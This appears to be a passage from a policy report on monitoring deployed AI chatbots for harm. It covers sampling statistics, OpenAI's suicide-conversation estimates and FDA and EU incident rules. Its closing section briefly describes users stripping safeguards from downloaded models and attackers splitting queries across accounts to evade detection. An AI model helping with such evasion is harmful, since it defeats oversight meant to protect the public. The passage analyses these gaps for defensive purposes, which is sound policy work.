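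Reviewers' errors make it much harder to detect a rise in harmful conversations. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of harmful conversations and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones. If harmful conversations are rare, most flags will be mistakes, and a doubling of harmful conversations will hardly change the total number of flags.

| Conversations reviewed a week | Reviewers | Flags expected at the normal rate | Flags expected after a doubling | Alarm at | Weeks in which the alarm catches the doubling |
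|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Perfect | 2 | 4 | 5 | 37% |
| 20,000 | Perfect | 20 | 40 | 28 | 98% |
| 2,000 | Imperfect | 22 | 23 | 30 | 10% |
| 20,000 | Imperfect | 216 | 232 | 241 | 28% |

The larger sample produces a little over 200 flagged conversations a week, and the company can recover most of the loss by having experts check all of them. If the experts remove all the false flags, the expected number of confirmed cases is 16 normally and 32 after a doubling, and an alarm set at 24 detects the doubling about 94% of the time. An automated grader could do the first reading, which would save most of the 667 hours.

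Random review is poor at detecting rarer harms. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, a weekly sample of 20,000 will usually contain none. If the rate doubled, an alarm triggered by two harmful conversations in the sample would go off in only about 6% of weeks. To find harms this rare, companies have to search for suspicious conversations or rely on people to report them.

### Patterns of use, reports and outcomes

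Companies can also study usage without having staff read individual conversations. Anthropic's Clio has a model summarise conversations, groups similar summaries and describes each group. Analysts might discover this way that many people use a general chatbot to adjust their insulin, which no test had covered. To avoid identifying anyone, Clio leaves out groups that come from too few people, so it can miss a serious harm that has affected only three people.

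Reports from users and clinicians can reveal a failure that nobody was looking for, even if it happened only once. According to RAPS, members of the 2024 committee suggested reporting errors to the manufacturer and to a central database, along with periodic internal reviews of chat transcripts. Grace Cordovano, a patient advocate who spoke at the meeting, wanted patients to have a formal way to report errors too. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news stories, can bring together similar cases involving different companies, but they are likely to miss harms too ordinary to make the news.

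None of these methods measures whether patients end up healthier. The committee therefore also recommended tracking patients' outcomes over the long term and monitoring how well people and the AI work together. Christopher Longhurst of UC San Diego Health told the meeting that a model for predicting sepsis had reduced deaths there. He also described software for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays, which at first influenced 20% of clinical decisions. It became less relevant as testing for the virus improved, and the hospital stopped using it in 2020. Repeating the original accuracy test would not have revealed that problem, because the software could have become less useful without becoming less accurate.

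An outcome study needs a comparison group, since patients' health can change for many reasons besides the chatbot. A staged release can provide one if the company chooses at random which clinics receive the chatbot first. Researchers can then compare patients at those clinics with patients at clinics still waiting for it. Such a comparison is much harder after a nationwide launch.

### How many users talk about suicide

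A company can learn a lot from its own logs. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI had said that month that ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users, so the estimate corresponds to about 1.2 million people a week.

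OpenAI worked with mental health experts to define the signs of distress and the responses it wanted, then looked for those signs in ChatGPT conversations. It warned that because such conversations are rare, small differences in method can change the figures considerably, and that its estimates might change as its methods improved.

Detection errors could change the estimate substantially. Suppose the detector catches 90% of the users it targets and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. The true share would be about 0.06%, or roughly 450,000 people. If it instead raised no false alarms but missed half the cases, the true share would be 0.3%, or 2.4 million people.

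Outsiders could not have measured this share. They can pose as a suicidal user and see how ChatGPT replies, but that doesn't tell them how many real users are suicidal. They could survey people or ask them to donate their chat histories, but people planning suicide may be especially unlikely to take part. Only OpenAI could examine the traffic and count everyone who used the product that week.

The 0.15% describes the problems people brought to the conversation, so it is not a rate of harm caused by the chatbot. A person may turn to ChatGPT because they are already suicidal, and may get a reply that helps. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would not give a yearly total either, because the same person may appear in many weeks.

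OpenAI separately ran automated evaluations on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An updated GPT-5 model behaved as intended 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. The improvement is encouraging, but OpenAI chose hard cases, so the 9% failure rate can't be applied to the 1.2 million people. To assess the risk to them, an outsider would need reviewed samples of the replies they received and some information about what happened to them afterwards.

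### Who holds the evidence and who may see it

According to MedTech Dive, the FDA's paper makes manufacturers responsible for monitoring, although clinicians, health care institutions, payers and others may have a role. In another MedTech Dive article, Kayla Cristales, an attorney at Haynes Boone, says the agency may end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves" for updates. The evidence can also be split between companies. A triage chatbot's manufacturer may hold the conversations, while the supplier of the underlying model knows when that model changed. Suppliers could at least list the available logs in the confidential file that the FDA might invite them to submit.

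Hospitals hold much of the evidence about patient outcomes. Longhurst wanted them to share responsibility for local testing and monitoring, but Thomas Maddox, a committee member, warned that smaller and rural hospitals often lack the data systems to do this. Strict monitoring duties could leave these hospitals without AI tools that richer ones can use. Elkin suggested that regional health information exchanges could do some of this work. The committee also wanted registries or nonprofits to pass results back to community hospitals, and it asked manufacturers to monitor outcomes separately for different demographic groups.

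Pooling results would also help regulators decide what to do when a device works well in some places and badly in others. Thomas Radman asked at the meeting whether poor results at one site should lead to a full recall. If many sites report in the same format, the FDA can see whether the problem comes from the device or from something unusual about that site.

US law generally requires medical device manufacturers to tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that their device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. The FDA publishes many of these reports in a searchable database called MAUDE. However, the FDA doesn't currently oversee general-purpose chatbots, so their makers have no such duty when someone is harmed after following a chatbot's medical advice.

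The EU AI Act covers more of these products. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Code of Practice gives its signatories deadlines for an initial report, which run from when they learn that their model was involved:

| Serious incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
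| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to someone's health | 15 days |

The Act separately requires makers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. These duties should alert a regulator to serious events, but they don't give it a random sample of ordinary conversations. METR's agreement with Anthropic, the strongest voluntary arrangement so far, doesn't provide such a sample either, because it excludes customer data.

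The EU's Digital Services Act offers a possible model for wider access. It allows approved researchers to request data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks. A similar rule for chatbots could let researchers submit an analysis for the company to run on its logs, and receive only the totals. An auditor would be more likely to catch errors if it could also draw its own random sample of conversations and have independent clinicians read them in a secure setting. It could then publish the number of harmful conversations, the number reviewed and the error rates of any automated grader, without releasing the conversations.

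### Harms that monitoring misses

Counts of incident reports don't reliably show how often a harm happens. Suppose a chatbot harms 100 people every month and 5% of them recognise the harm and report it, so the regulator receives five reports. If a news story raises the reporting rate to 15%, the regulator will receive 15 the next month, although the chatbot is no more dangerous. The FDA warns that reports in MAUDE, its medical device database, can't establish how often an event occurs. To estimate a rate, a regulator would also need to know how many people used the product and what share of harms they report.

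Many people will never realise they have something to report. If a chatbot tells a man with a tight chest to see a doctor later in the week, he may thank it and close the app. Even if he dies that night, the chatbot's maker sees only a polite conversation. A medical reviewer might notice the bad advice, but would need the man's health records to know what happened next. Linking conversations to health records would reveal such cases, but it would also combine some of the most private information people have.

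Stronger privacy protection can make monitoring less effective. Users who delete their conversations may also delete evidence of a fault, and a company that stores no conversations can't look for earlier cases. But tighter surveillance could discourage a suicidal person from saying anything. Asking users for permission to study their conversations respects their choice, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

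Once people download a model and run it on their own computers, the developer can't monitor its use because it receives none of their conversations. Users can also remove the model's safeguards. A hospital that uses a downloaded model can keep its own logs, so a regulator could make the hospital responsible for monitoring. No comparable institution monitors how private individuals use the model. If outsiders discover a dangerous fault, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't withdraw the copies people already have.

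Some harms are too severe for a developer to learn about from experience, even if it sees every conversation. If a chatbot helped one person release a dangerous pathogen, that single case could be a catastrophe. The developer can watch for earlier signs, such as repeated attempts to get round the safeguards, and block the account. But a patient attacker might spread the questions over several accounts and products, so that no single developer saw enough to act. For harms of this kind, evidence that the model can't help, or that its safeguards will hold, has to come before release.
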